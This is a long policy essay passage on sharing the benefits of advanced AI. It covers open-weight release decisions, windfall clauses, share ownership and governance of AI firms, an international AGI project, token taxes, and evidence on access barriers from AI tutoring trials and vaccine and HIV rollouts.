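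Some people without access to the model still benefit from it. When a vetted company finds a flaw in Linux and Linux's developers fix it, the fix protects everyone who installs the update. People benefit least if they can't install updates or if they depend on software that no vetted company will ever examine, such as a system written for one country's hospitals. The model's developer could reach more of them by letting national cybersecurity teams vouch for local defenders and by paying for those defenders to use the model. It should also publish how many applicants it accepts from each country, so that outsiders can see which countries are missing.

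### The 2026 debate over a ban

In July 2026 some American officials considered a much blunter approach, just after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarises New York Times reporting, says officials debated sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models. Some had proposed similar measures the year before, including making American hosts of Chinese models liable for security breaches. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation stopped these proposals, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026).

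Much of the case for restrictions comes from the House committees' November report. The committees compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE telecoms equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. A model would be harder to remove, because people can rename it and build it into other products. The committees also say that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and are now giving powerful hacking tools to anyone who wants them.

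Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), also signed by Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opposes a ban. The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate, and compares bans to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

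Anthropic didn't sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Amodei denied this. He wrote that stopping American businesses from using the models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. He also disagreed with the signatories' view that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences took years.

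Companies on every side had a financial interest. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares and would have gained from weaker competition. Amodei's objection to a ban is persuasive partly because a ban would have helped his company. A ban would also have done some harm abroad, since an American cloud company might have had to stop hosting a Chinese model that a ministry relied on, while attackers kept their copies.

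The administration backed off after the industry protested. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that by mid-October it had taken no new blacklist action over the alleged copying. Congress instead advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative.

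### Deciding whether to publish

Without a ban or mandatory tests, developers have to judge their own releases. For each release, a developer should ask what the model would give attackers that they don't already have, and whether defenders can use the time before attackers get it.

Attackers already have the best open-weight models and some illicit access to closed ones. A public project like Apertus, whose models are far weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, would give them almost nothing new, so it needn't delay releasing its weights because of them. Publishing the weights of a model as good as the best closed ones would help attackers a lot, even though they can sometimes rent those, because nobody can monitor a private copy or shut it off.

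The programmer antirez argues that open models are less dangerous than people think, because they come out after similar closed models have been on sale for some time. He worries more about leaks from the closed companies. His argument is a fair defence of a developer well behind the frontier, but it doesn't work for a model whose closest equivalent was available only to vetted users, because most defenders couldn't use that equivalent to prepare.

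A developer could also misuse the comparison. If ten developers in turn publish models, each slightly better than the last, each can truthfully say its model added little, although together they have added a great deal. Each should also ask how soon attackers would get the same ability if it did not release its model. Holding back delays attackers by a few weeks at most if a rival is about to publish an equally strong model, but if nobody else is close, the developer's release date determines when attackers get the ability.

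The usefulness of the interval depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose an organisation repairs half of its remaining known weaknesses every *h* months. After *t* months, the share left is 2 to the power −*t*/*h*. A bank that repairs half every month has 3 per cent left after five months. A hospital that needs six months to repair half still has 56 per cent left after five months, and would take two and a half years to reach the bank's 3 per cent. Developers are unlikely to hold weights back that long for the sake of hospitals, so paying for technicians and new computers would protect hospitals better than a slightly longer delay.

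For some dangers, no realistic delay before publishing a model's weights is long enough. If a model could help someone start a pandemic and the defence would take years to build, waiting a few months would barely reduce the risk, and the developer shouldn't publish the weights at all. The first developer to build superintelligence would have no earlier open model to compare it with and no idea how fast defenders could adapt, so it should keep the weights closed at launch. It would then owe people their share of the benefits in some other way.

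## Sharing income, ownership and control of a closed system

A developer that keeps its weights closed can still give outsiders money, shares in the company or a vote on what it does. Having one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A company could give most of its profits to the poor while its founders made every decision, and a country could have a vote in an AI project that never paid the country's citizens anything.

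### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out how a developer might promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The developer would sign a contract with a separate organisation, the distributor, which would spend the money for the benefit of humanity. The amount due would depend on the developer's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. As with income tax, each rate would apply only to the profits within its bracket.

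The table applies their illustrative rates to a company whose profits equal 2 per cent of world output, assuming for simplicity that world output is $120 trillion a year.

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Profits in the bracket | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $1.08 trillion | $10.8 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.2 trillion | $240 billion |
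| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |
| Total | | $2.4 trillion | $250.8 billion |

The company would pay 0.209 per cent of world output, or about 10 per cent of its profits. Divided equally among 8.3 billion people, this comes to $30 each per year. That is nearly 3 per cent of income for someone living on $3 a day, but most people in rich countries would barely notice it. If the distributor gave everything to the poorest billion people, each would get about $250 a year.

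Even these payments would begin only once a company's annual profit reached $120 billion, far more than Anthropic earns. O’Keefe and colleagues found no company in history with profits above 1 per cent of world output, and only Saudi Aramco was above 0.1 per cent at the time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. At that rate, its profit would be about $7.4 billion a year.

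The high threshold makes the promise cheap for a company that signs early. In a shorter paper, also titled *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060. Adjusting for the small chance and the long wait, they estimated that the promise would cost $649 million, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They also thought American law would allow it, because courts judge a company's gift by what its directors could reasonably expect when they agreed to it. They compared the promise to executive stock options, which may cost little when granted and later be worth billions.

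Both arguments weaken as the windfall becomes more likely. With a 10 per cent chance of the same profits, the promise would cost $6.5 billion, and shareholders would have more reason to challenge it. The time to ask the current leaders to sign may therefore be running out.

The proposal leaves open who would decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues want a distributor that is effective, accountable and acceptable to both the public and the companies. They don't settle whether it should give the same amount to each country, give the same amount to each person, or give more to the poor. Recipients would have a say only if the distributor gave them one.

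*England & Wales & Windfalls*, an analysis of the clause under English law, warns that a developer could also avoid paying by issuing dividends to its shareholders so that the clause isn't triggered. It recommends stating the contract's purpose at the start and requiring the developer to act in good faith. It also advises developers and industry bodies not to promote the clause loudly, since urging competitors to sign might break competition law. This is awkward for a company that wants its promise to reassure the public, because people need to know about the promise first.

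O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxing the windfall might be better overall, but argue that a windfall clause needs the agreement of only one company instead of a political majority, and can pay people in any country. *Democratising AI (2023)* presents the clause as a middle way, because taxes may not be enough if a few laboratories earn monopoly profits.

Developers have shown little interest in windfall clauses. The Metaculus question *Will Any Major AI Company Commit to an AI Windfall Clause* (2020) had a 2025 deadline and resolved as "No". No major developer is known to have adopted one since.

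### OpenAI's charter and foundation

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. In its 2018 charter, it promised to use any influence it gained over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". The charter didn't specify an amount of money, but the company's early structure capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Any returns above investors' caps belonged to the non-profit that controlled the company.

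In October 2025 OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. It said the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. The foundation also appoints the company's directors. It pledged $25 billion for health research and for protection against the risks of AI, with no deadline for spending it.

Replacing the cap with a 26 per cent stake gives the non-profit more after a modest success, but much less after the kind of success that the charter is about. In a simplified example, investors put in $1 billion and the old cap limits what they can take out to $100 billion. If the company were worth $120 billion, the non-profit would get $20 billion under the cap and $31 billion from the stake. If it were worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would get $900 billion under the cap and $260 billion from the stake.

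OpenAI also had an agreement that would have limited Microsoft's rights to its technology once it reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the clause changed and was eventually dropped. The two companies could drop it because nobody else was a party to the contract. A windfall clause would have the same weakness if the company controlled the distributor. It would bind the company only if the distributor were independent and willing to sue.

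### Open Global Investment

People could also share in the profits by owning part of the company. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI and let people and governments around the world buy shares. The model has five elements:

- wide international shareholding
- protection against a government seizing the company
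- stronger corporate governance than big companies usually have
- rules for responsible AI development, set by the host government
- whatever further international agreements prove possible

Bostrom separates a share's profits from its votes. In his example, all shares earn the same profits, but each Class A share carries one vote, each Class B share ten, and each Class C share a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy Class A. Only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy Class B or Class C, and some of the Class C shares would go to founders. He suggests letting even rival powers invest, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.

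He prefers this model mainly because it could start immediately. A national project like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, would need enormous public funding and would exclude everyone outside one country. A joint project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would be fairer, but governments would be slow to set it up and would struggle to keep its secrets with an international staff. Intelsat, an intergovernmental body that built a satellite network, is closer to his model because its members invested money and earned a return. But an Intelsat for AGI would still need a treaty and government funds, whereas companies already have investors and can rely on well-tested property law. He concedes that other countries might find an Intelsat for AGI more legitimate and would prefer profits that the United States couldn't tax.

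Private ownership also gives powerful people a reason to protect the arrangement. If politicians and wealthy families in many countries own shares, they will oppose a government that tries to seize the company. Rival states that can earn money from the leading project may feel less need to race against it, although Bostrom doesn't expect this to make them give up their own projects.

Bostrom acknowledges that people without savings can't buy shares, but asks what the realistic alternative would be. He compares open investment with a project owned equally by all Americans, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the American project, 4.2 per cent of the world's people would own everything, for a coefficient of about 0.96. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment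 would be slightly more equal.

The poorest people, such as a farmer in Malawi with no savings, would own nothing under either arrangement. The coefficient improves because well-off people in France and Japan own something. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on behalf of the poor. That would work, but the model doesn't require anyone to make such a gift.

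Letting people buy shares is also a poor way to meet a project's obligations to them, because someone who pays the market price gets an investment worth about what they paid. A girl in Azerbaijan whom the project endangers has a claim to some benefit for free, and offering to sell her a share doesn't meet that claim.

Bostrom expects taxes and competition between AI companies to spread the benefits further. But under his model, governments would promise investors not to impose confiscatory taxes. A broad enough promise could prevent a government from taxing a windfall when the public most needed the money.

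### Anthropic's shares and pledges

Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 is a useful test of Bostrom's model, and it met his first condition fairly well. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the offering raised about $81 billion before the banks bought extra shares, and that several large suppliers bought another $26 billion of stock privately. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account could then buy shares at the offer price of $83 each, which is about four weeks' income for someone living on $3 a day.

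Anthropic's shareholders have hardly any control. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the company's October filing created five classes of common stock but offered only one for sale. A single Class F share, owned by a company of the seven co-founders, carries 50.1 per cent of the general vote and no claim on profits. The ordinary Class A shares together carry the other 49.9 per cent. Zinner explains that the general vote elects three of the seven directors, so a person who bought every Class A share still couldn't elect one. Google and Amazon each own more than a tenth of the company, but their shares are in another class that has no general vote.

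A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses the other four directors, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. This partly meets Bostrom's demand for stronger governance, since most of the board doesn't depend on investors who want quick profits. But the trustees choose their own successors, and nobody outside the company's circle has a vote. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule the trust if employees support them. The founders' special vote lapses once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days.

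Bostrom's model allows founders extra votes, but he hoped control would spread widely too. He argued that a foreign government worried about AGI could peacefully gain some influence by buying voting shares. At Anthropic, such a government could buy a claim on the profits but no real influence. Anthropic's private ownership also did not protect it from the American government, whose licensing order in June made it switch off two of its models for everyone.

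Anthropic has gone further in sharing income. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values at $112 billion. About half the employees have also pledged shares, and the company adds up to three for each one they give. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a further 5 per cent of the company's shares for a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Together these commitments would dedicate roughly 20 per cent of Anthropic's shares to the public good, according to the announcement as quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026).

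The founders' pledge alone is worth more than $13 for every person alive, or about one Anthropic share for each of the world's poorest billion people. But the founders can give the shares away without losing their special vote, so the pledge would redistribute money but not control. It is also voluntary and revocable, as the title of Canelakes' article indicates. Anthropic's description of the pledge doesn't commit the founders to particular recipients, so the money could go mainly to American universities.

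The Public Benefit Fund resembles a windfall clause paid in shares, because it is supposed to grow with the company. The board may add 2 per cent of the shares for every 50 per cent rise in Anthropic's value above a baseline. At ten times the baseline value, the fund would reach 15 per cent if each rise is measured from the previous one, or 41 per cent if each is measured from the original baseline. But every addition is at the board's discretion, so it could leave the fund at 5 per cent.

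A 5 per cent stake has one clear advantage over the windfall clause: it has value from the start. Measured as a share of profits, it would be worth more than the payments in O'Keefe and colleagues' schedule until the company's profits reached about 1.3 per cent of world output. Above that, the company would give away more under the clause.

The fund's main weakness is its lack of independence from Anthropic, which set it up as a wholly owned company. Anthropic chose this structure so that it could move between forms of giving, which might include direct payments to particular populations. Three days after the announcement, Anthropic still hadn't disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). People in poor countries can't sue the fund for a share of the money, because it has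 made them no specific promise.

### An international project modelled on Intelsat

A project run by governments could give other countries a formal vote. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organisation Forethought describes one in unusual detail, including a draft treaty, though it says many of the specifics are probably wrong. Forethought tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but worries about bureaucracy and about concentrating so much power in one place.

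The project would have nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are important to making advanced chips. Other countries and very large companies could join later by buying shares. China would be welcome to join, and Taiwan would not be a founder, to make that more likely. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more existing companies to train them.

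| Holder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Later members, including companies | 23% |
| Reserved for all countries in good standing | 10% |

Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. The United States could therefore make most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a system, releasing its weights or changing the values it follows, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. The other countries couldn't reach two-thirds without the United States, so it could veto major decisions, but it couldn't launch AGI by itself.

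A country that didn't join could still be "in good standing" if it agreed not to train frontier models. It would get cheap access to the project's AI with some restrictions, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate its sovereignty, and part of the reserved 10 per cent. Half of that 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population.

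Suppose the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid it all out, and that 190 countries qualified for the reserved shares. Malawi, with about 22 million people, would get roughly $400 million, or $18 a person. India would get about $9 billion, but only $6 a person, because the equal division among countries favours small ones. These payments would go to governments, which might not pass them on. Malawi's share of about 0.04 per cent would also leave it far below the 1 per cent of investment a country needs for a board seat.

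Countries that refused to stop training frontier models would lose all of this and be shut out of trade in AI. The threat helps to enforce safety rules, but people could lose benefits they have a claim to as individuals because of their government's decision. Forethought itself calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that the likely alternative is one country making every decision.

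The United States would give up some control, so the other founders would need to offer something in return. They could guarantee it supplies of chips and chip-making machines, share the cost and let their scientists take part. They could also threaten to withhold those supplies. Such threats seem far-fetched today, but Forethought argues that governments would behave differently if they expected superintelligence soon and feared losing all influence over it.

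Once the project existed, it would have stronger protection than a contract. Half of its data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the centres down. If the technology permits, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and using them would require six founders to agree. These measures are meant to keep the United States from taking over the project after achieving AGI. They don't protect countries outside the founding group, which would have no switches.

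The effect on speed could go either way. Forethought wants training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which would bring AGI sooner. In return, the project would have a big enough lead to pause for a few months at dangerous moments. That lead depends on having no serious rival, but Intelsat had several, as the Soviet Union built a competing satellite system and other countries launched their own.

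### Taxes on AI use and public funds

A government can get some of the income from AI by taxing it, without building AI or buying shares. This is difficult for most governments because the companies and the advanced chips are in a few rich countries. Tax on a company's profits goes mainly to the country where it is based, and multinationals are good at recording their profits where taxes are low. Malawi, for example, can't tax an American company's profits just because Malawians use its chatbot.

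*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a token tax, a surcharge on the tokens an AI model processes, collected where people use the model. If a customer's bill is $1 and the rate is 10 per cent, the AI company pays the customer's government 10 cents. The tax would apply to sales to final customers but not to sales between businesses, which should discourage investment less than taxing both. It would raise revenue even for countries that have no AI companies.

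AI companies have an incentive to under-report how many tokens they sell, so Irwin and colleagues would make the cloud companies that run the models check the figures. Checks would start with tests that don't need access to the model's inner workings. If these fail, the government would charge a standard rate based on average use, and if that fails too, auditors would inspect the system directly. An AI company that owns the data centre would be checking itself, so the authorities would need to watch it more closely.

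A poor country may also find the tax hard to impose. It has no authority over a data centre in Virginia and may have to rely on American cooperation, or threaten to stop the company selling to its citizens. A government whose hospitals depend on an American model would hesitate to start a dispute. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge the objection that AI superpowers could veto such taxes. The tax is also hard to apply to people who run an open-weight model on their own machines, which Irwin and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

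A token tax also raises less where people use less AI. Suppose that five million of a country's 22 million people each spend $2 a month on it. A 10 per cent tax would raise $12 million a year, or about 55 cents per resident. Users might pay much of that if the company raised its prices to cover the tax. The tax would then make AI more expensive in a country trying to get cheap AI to its clinics. People could also pay more tax if their language uses more tokens for the same sentence, so Irwin and colleagues want rates that take language into account.

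The token tax therefore helps countries keep some of the money their citizens already spend on AI. Large amounts will move from rich countries to poor ones only if the rich countries send them. They could pay a fixed share of their AI tax revenue into an international fund that pays people directly. If people in rich countries spent $1 trillion a year on AI, a 10 per cent tax would raise $100 billion. Sending a tenth of that abroad would give the poorest billion people $10 each a year.

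A public fund could hold shares in AI companies instead of cash. Bostrom mentions sovereign wealth funds and even an investment vehicle under UN control as possible shareholders. A country with AI companies might tax them in stock, so that the fund's income grew with their profits. A country without them would have to buy the shares at market prices, which Norway could afford more easily than Malawi. An international fund is therefore most useful if the developers' home countries contribute the shares.

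A legislature can take away any benefit it grants. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass the tax early, while they still depend on their citizens' work. A treaty would make payments to people abroad harder to cancel, though a powerful country could still withdraw.

### Comparing reach, enforceability and speed

| Instrument | Reach | Enforceability | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | Potentially everyone, but only after huge profits | Good if an independent distributor can sue | Little before launch |
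| Open Global Investment | People and funds that can afford shares | Strong for investors, absent for everyone else | Probably faster, as capital is easier to raise |
| Intelsat-style project | Members first, then countries that follow its rules | Strong among founders, weaker for others | Faster training, with more room to pause |
| Token taxes and public funds | Taxpaying countries, and others if governments share | Strong at home, weak across borders | Slightly slower if prices rise |

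None of these instruments gives a poor person abroad both a reliable income and a say. The windfall clause could reach the most people, but no company has signed one. Open investment is the easiest to put into practice, and Anthropic's sale shows that it can raise enormous sums quickly. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion for general purposes, including computing power. Open investment requires the least from the rich, but because it can fund computing power, it is also the instrument most likely to bring the launch forward before anyone has promised the poor a share.

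Gifts of shares can also create an incentive for speed. A foundation that holds only one company's stock loses money if that company falls behind, so its trustees may hesitate to support a pause. The foundation may also have little to give away if a competitor wins. A fund with shares in all the leading developers would avoid both problems, because it would have income whichever company came first and no reason to want a particular one to hurry. Bostrom gives similar advice to investors who worry that one company will end up with a monopoly.

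Like other gifts to outsiders, such a fund wouldn't do much to slow the race, but companies could set it up without waiting for a treaty. Each would transfer perhaps 5 per cent of its shares now, so that it couldn't change its mind if they turned out to be worth a trillion dollars. The shares would go to trustees the company couldn't dismiss, some of them chosen by people in the countries that would otherwise wait longest for the benefits. The trust deed should state who the beneficiaries are and let them sue if the trustees neglect them.

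## Getting the benefits to people and checking that they arrive

Money from a trust, or a good medical model that anyone may use, helps people only once it reaches them. Suppose a mother in rural Malawi takes her feverish child to a clinic. AI can already suggest what to test for, and the nurse could ask it, but several things could still prevent the child from getting better treatment.

### From a released model to a patient

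The clinic may have no electricity. International agencies report that about 666 million people lacked it in 2023, some 85 per cent of them in sub-Saharan Africa. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated in the same year that about a billion people in poorer countries depended on health facilities with unreliable electricity or none. If the model runs elsewhere, a solar panel is a cheap way to power the phone used to reach it. A clinic running its own large model needs far more power, on top of the hosting costs.

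People need an Internet connection to use a model that runs elsewhere. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that a third of humanity was offline, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a figure of two billion, which is closer to a quarter and matches the latest estimate from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that counts Internet users. The agency found that 94 per cent of people in high-income countries were online in 2025, compared with 23 per cent in low-income countries.

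Most people who don't use mobile Internet live where there is a signal. In its 2025 report, the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, counted about 300 million people without mobile broadband coverage and about ten times as many who had coverage but didn't use it. One reason is that the cheapest Internet phone costs the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries roughly half a month's income.

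Language is a barrier even for people who are online. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) cites a brief in which the UN's scientific panel on AI found that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. Even Apertus, the Swiss model, was trained on text in only about a quarter of the world's 7,000 or so living languages, and training on some text in a language doesn't make a model good at it. Malawian nurses train in English, so the model might handle the nurse's questions perfectly but misinterpret what the mother says in Chichewa about the fever.

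Then the clinic needs enough staff to act on the advice. The WHO expects a shortage of 11 million health workers in 2030, mostly in poorer countries. Governments also have to approve the tool, buy it and decide who is responsible when it makes a mistake. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) reports that 59 per cent of member states, and 84 per cent of the least developed countries, had no national AI strategy in 2024. This is a weak measure, because a ministry can publish a strategy and change nothing, but a ministry without one probably has nobody whose job is to get AI into clinics.

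A $20 monthly AI subscription would take 22 per cent of the income of someone living on $3 a day, as one person in ten does. If a ministry pays for each token instead, the same sentence costs more in languages that need more tokens to express it.

Finally, people have to trust the advice about as much as it deserves. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39 per cent in advanced ones. We can learn little from the survey about people who have never been online. High trust is dangerous where the model is weak, since a nurse who believes a wrong answer in Chichewa may do more harm than one who ignores it.

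If each of these seven barriers independently stopped one person in five, only 21 per cent of people would get the benefit (0.8 to the power of 7). In practice the same people tend to face several barriers at once, so more than 21 per cent would get it. But this also means that removing one barrier, such as price, may not help the people who face the most barriers.

### Two trials of AI tutors

Google and Fab AI, an education organisation, removed most of these barriers for a few weeks in Sierra Leone. Their *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial with 1,763 students aged 13 or over in 12 government-supported secondary schools. Within each school and year group, the researchers randomly assigned half the mathematics classes to use Google's Gemini tutor and the rest to continue with ordinary lessons. All the teachers had the same one-day training before they knew which classes would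 get the tutor.

The teachers were asked to use Gemini for eight weeks, in two of their four weekly mathematics periods. They wrote the opening prompts themselves, and students worked in pairs on a shared tablet or computer. An outside company set and marked the tests without knowing which students had used the tutor.

The classes with Gemini gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The researchers equate this to between 1.2 and 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The 0.26 estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49.

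Stronger students gained most. The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation a student started above the average. If the relationship is linear, a student who began one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45, and one who began one standard deviation below gained about 0.06. The average gain hides this difference, which should worry anyone who wants the technology to help those who are furthest behind. Google and Fab AI acknowledge the difference and suspect that weaker reading and unfamiliarity with computers held some students back.

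Each school in the trial also had a monitor who charged the devices and fixed technical problems, which an ordinary school wouldn't have. Because the other classes had neither the devices nor the new style of lesson, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the AI.

In the second, much longer trial, *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, over two school years. In each school they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups. Students in those groups who were behind in mathematics used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, with its AI tutor Khanmigo during their daily remedial sessions. The other year groups had their usual remedial teaching, which often included software without an AI tutor.

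Students in the chosen years gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. Earlier studies had found similar gains per hour of practice on Khan Academy without the Khanmigo tutor. That comparison isn't randomised, so the tutor may have contributed something, but students hardly used it. Although 96 per cent tried it, the median student sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

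In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, its founder, Sal Khan, instead stresses the estimated gain of 0.14 for a student who takes part actively for a full year. That figure is a fair guide to what the programme can do for such a student. A school board deciding whether to buy it needs the smaller figure, because it will also be paying for students who stop taking part.

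The results may differ for several reasons. Teachers in Sierra Leone built the lesson around the tutor, while students in Tennessee could finish their exercises without it. Schools in Sierra Leone are also short of qualified teachers, so students there had less other help. Finally, everyone in the Tennessee trial had started behind, like the students in Sierra Leone who gained least.

Other evidence points to the importance of supervision. Students in one AI tutoring programme were supposed to do two half-hour sessions a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another, according to LA School Report. In *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal studied 83 government boarding schools in India that all had Khan Academy, and they report large gains from helping schools use it. A developer that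 gives a ministry free accounts therefore still has the harder task of getting students to use them. The Tennessee programme cost only about $15 per student a year, but even that would take more than a quarter of the education budget in low-income countries, which the World Bank says spend about $55 a year per child.

### The access lag for vaccines and HIV medicines

Medicine offers better measurements of the access lag, because records show when treatments became available and researchers can estimate how many people died waiting.

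Britain gave the first dose of a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Measured by date of first use, Guinea, one of the world's poorest countries, was only about three weeks behind. But by 18 January 2021 Guinea had vaccinated 25 people, while richer countries had given more than 39 million doses. COVAX, an international scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, sent its first doses to Ghana in late February. At the end of 2021, about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

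Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated in 2022 that about 600,000 more people would have survived if every country had met the WHO's target of vaccinating 40 per cent of its people against Covid-19 by the end of 2021. Moore and colleagues at the University of Warwick estimated that 1.3 million more people would have survived if countries had shared the available doses fairly. Both figures come from models and depend on what each team assumed would have happened otherwise.

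An early licence shortened poorer countries' wait for a Covid vaccine. In mid-2020, before anyone knew whether the Oxford vaccine worked, AstraZeneca agreed to let the Serum Institute of India make it for them. But this supply depended on Indian exports, and in March 2021 India faced a huge wave of infections and halted most of them for months. Some doses that did arrive went unused, and that May Malawi burned nearly 20,000 that had expired. They had arrived less than three weeks before their expiry date, and many people were wary of the vaccine.

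The lag for HIV treatment was much longer. Doctors in rich countries began using effective combinations of drugs in 1996, which cost more than $10,000 per patient a year. Brazil passed a law that year to provide the drugs free, which shows that a country didn't have to be rich to act quickly. Botswana's public programme began in 2002 and South Africa's in 2004. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving treatment, roughly 2 per cent of those who needed it.

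Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that South Africa lost more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005 because its government didn't introduce an HIV treatment programme it could have run. President Thabo Mbeki doubted that HIV caused AIDS, and his government turned down or restricted medicines that donors offered, so a cheaper drug would not have saved those people. The estimate covers one country for six years, so the delay in treatment certainly caused more deaths worldwide.

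Elsewhere, price mattered a great deal. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of generic HIV drugs for $350 a year. That was still about a third of the income of someone living on $3 a day, so somebody else had to pay. Two new funders, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the American government programme PEPFAR, began doing so in 2002 and 2003. A year's treatment now costs less than $45, and more than 30 million people worldwide receive it.

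Lenacapavir, a newer HIV medicine, arrived much faster. The twice-yearly injection, which prevents infection, won American approval in June 2025, and the first supplies reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. Its maker, Gilead, had licensed six generic manufacturers before the approval. But the first shipments were small and generic versions are not due until 2027, so most people who could use the drug will wait much longer than five months.

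### What sets the pace

Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so a superintelligent designer could have saved at most two days. Trials then took most of 2020, and delivery to poor countries took longer still.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) generalise this point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think "the speed of human and organizational change" will limit the pace of that transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They disagree both with people who expect superintelligence to remove such obstacles and with those who treat them as permanent. For instance, if clinical trials delay new drugs, they ask whether regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe.

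Their case is largely historical. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, uses the example of electricity. For nearly 40 years after the first power stations, electricity did little for factories' measured productivity, because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. AI could spread faster, since many people already have the phone they need. It might also help with the obstacles by planning better trials or training nurses. Kapoor and colleagues wrote the 2026 essay to launch a research organisation that will study these bottlenecks, so they have some interest in the bottlenecks being important. But the vaccine and HIV cases support their argument, at least for the people who wait longest and for AI short of superintelligence.

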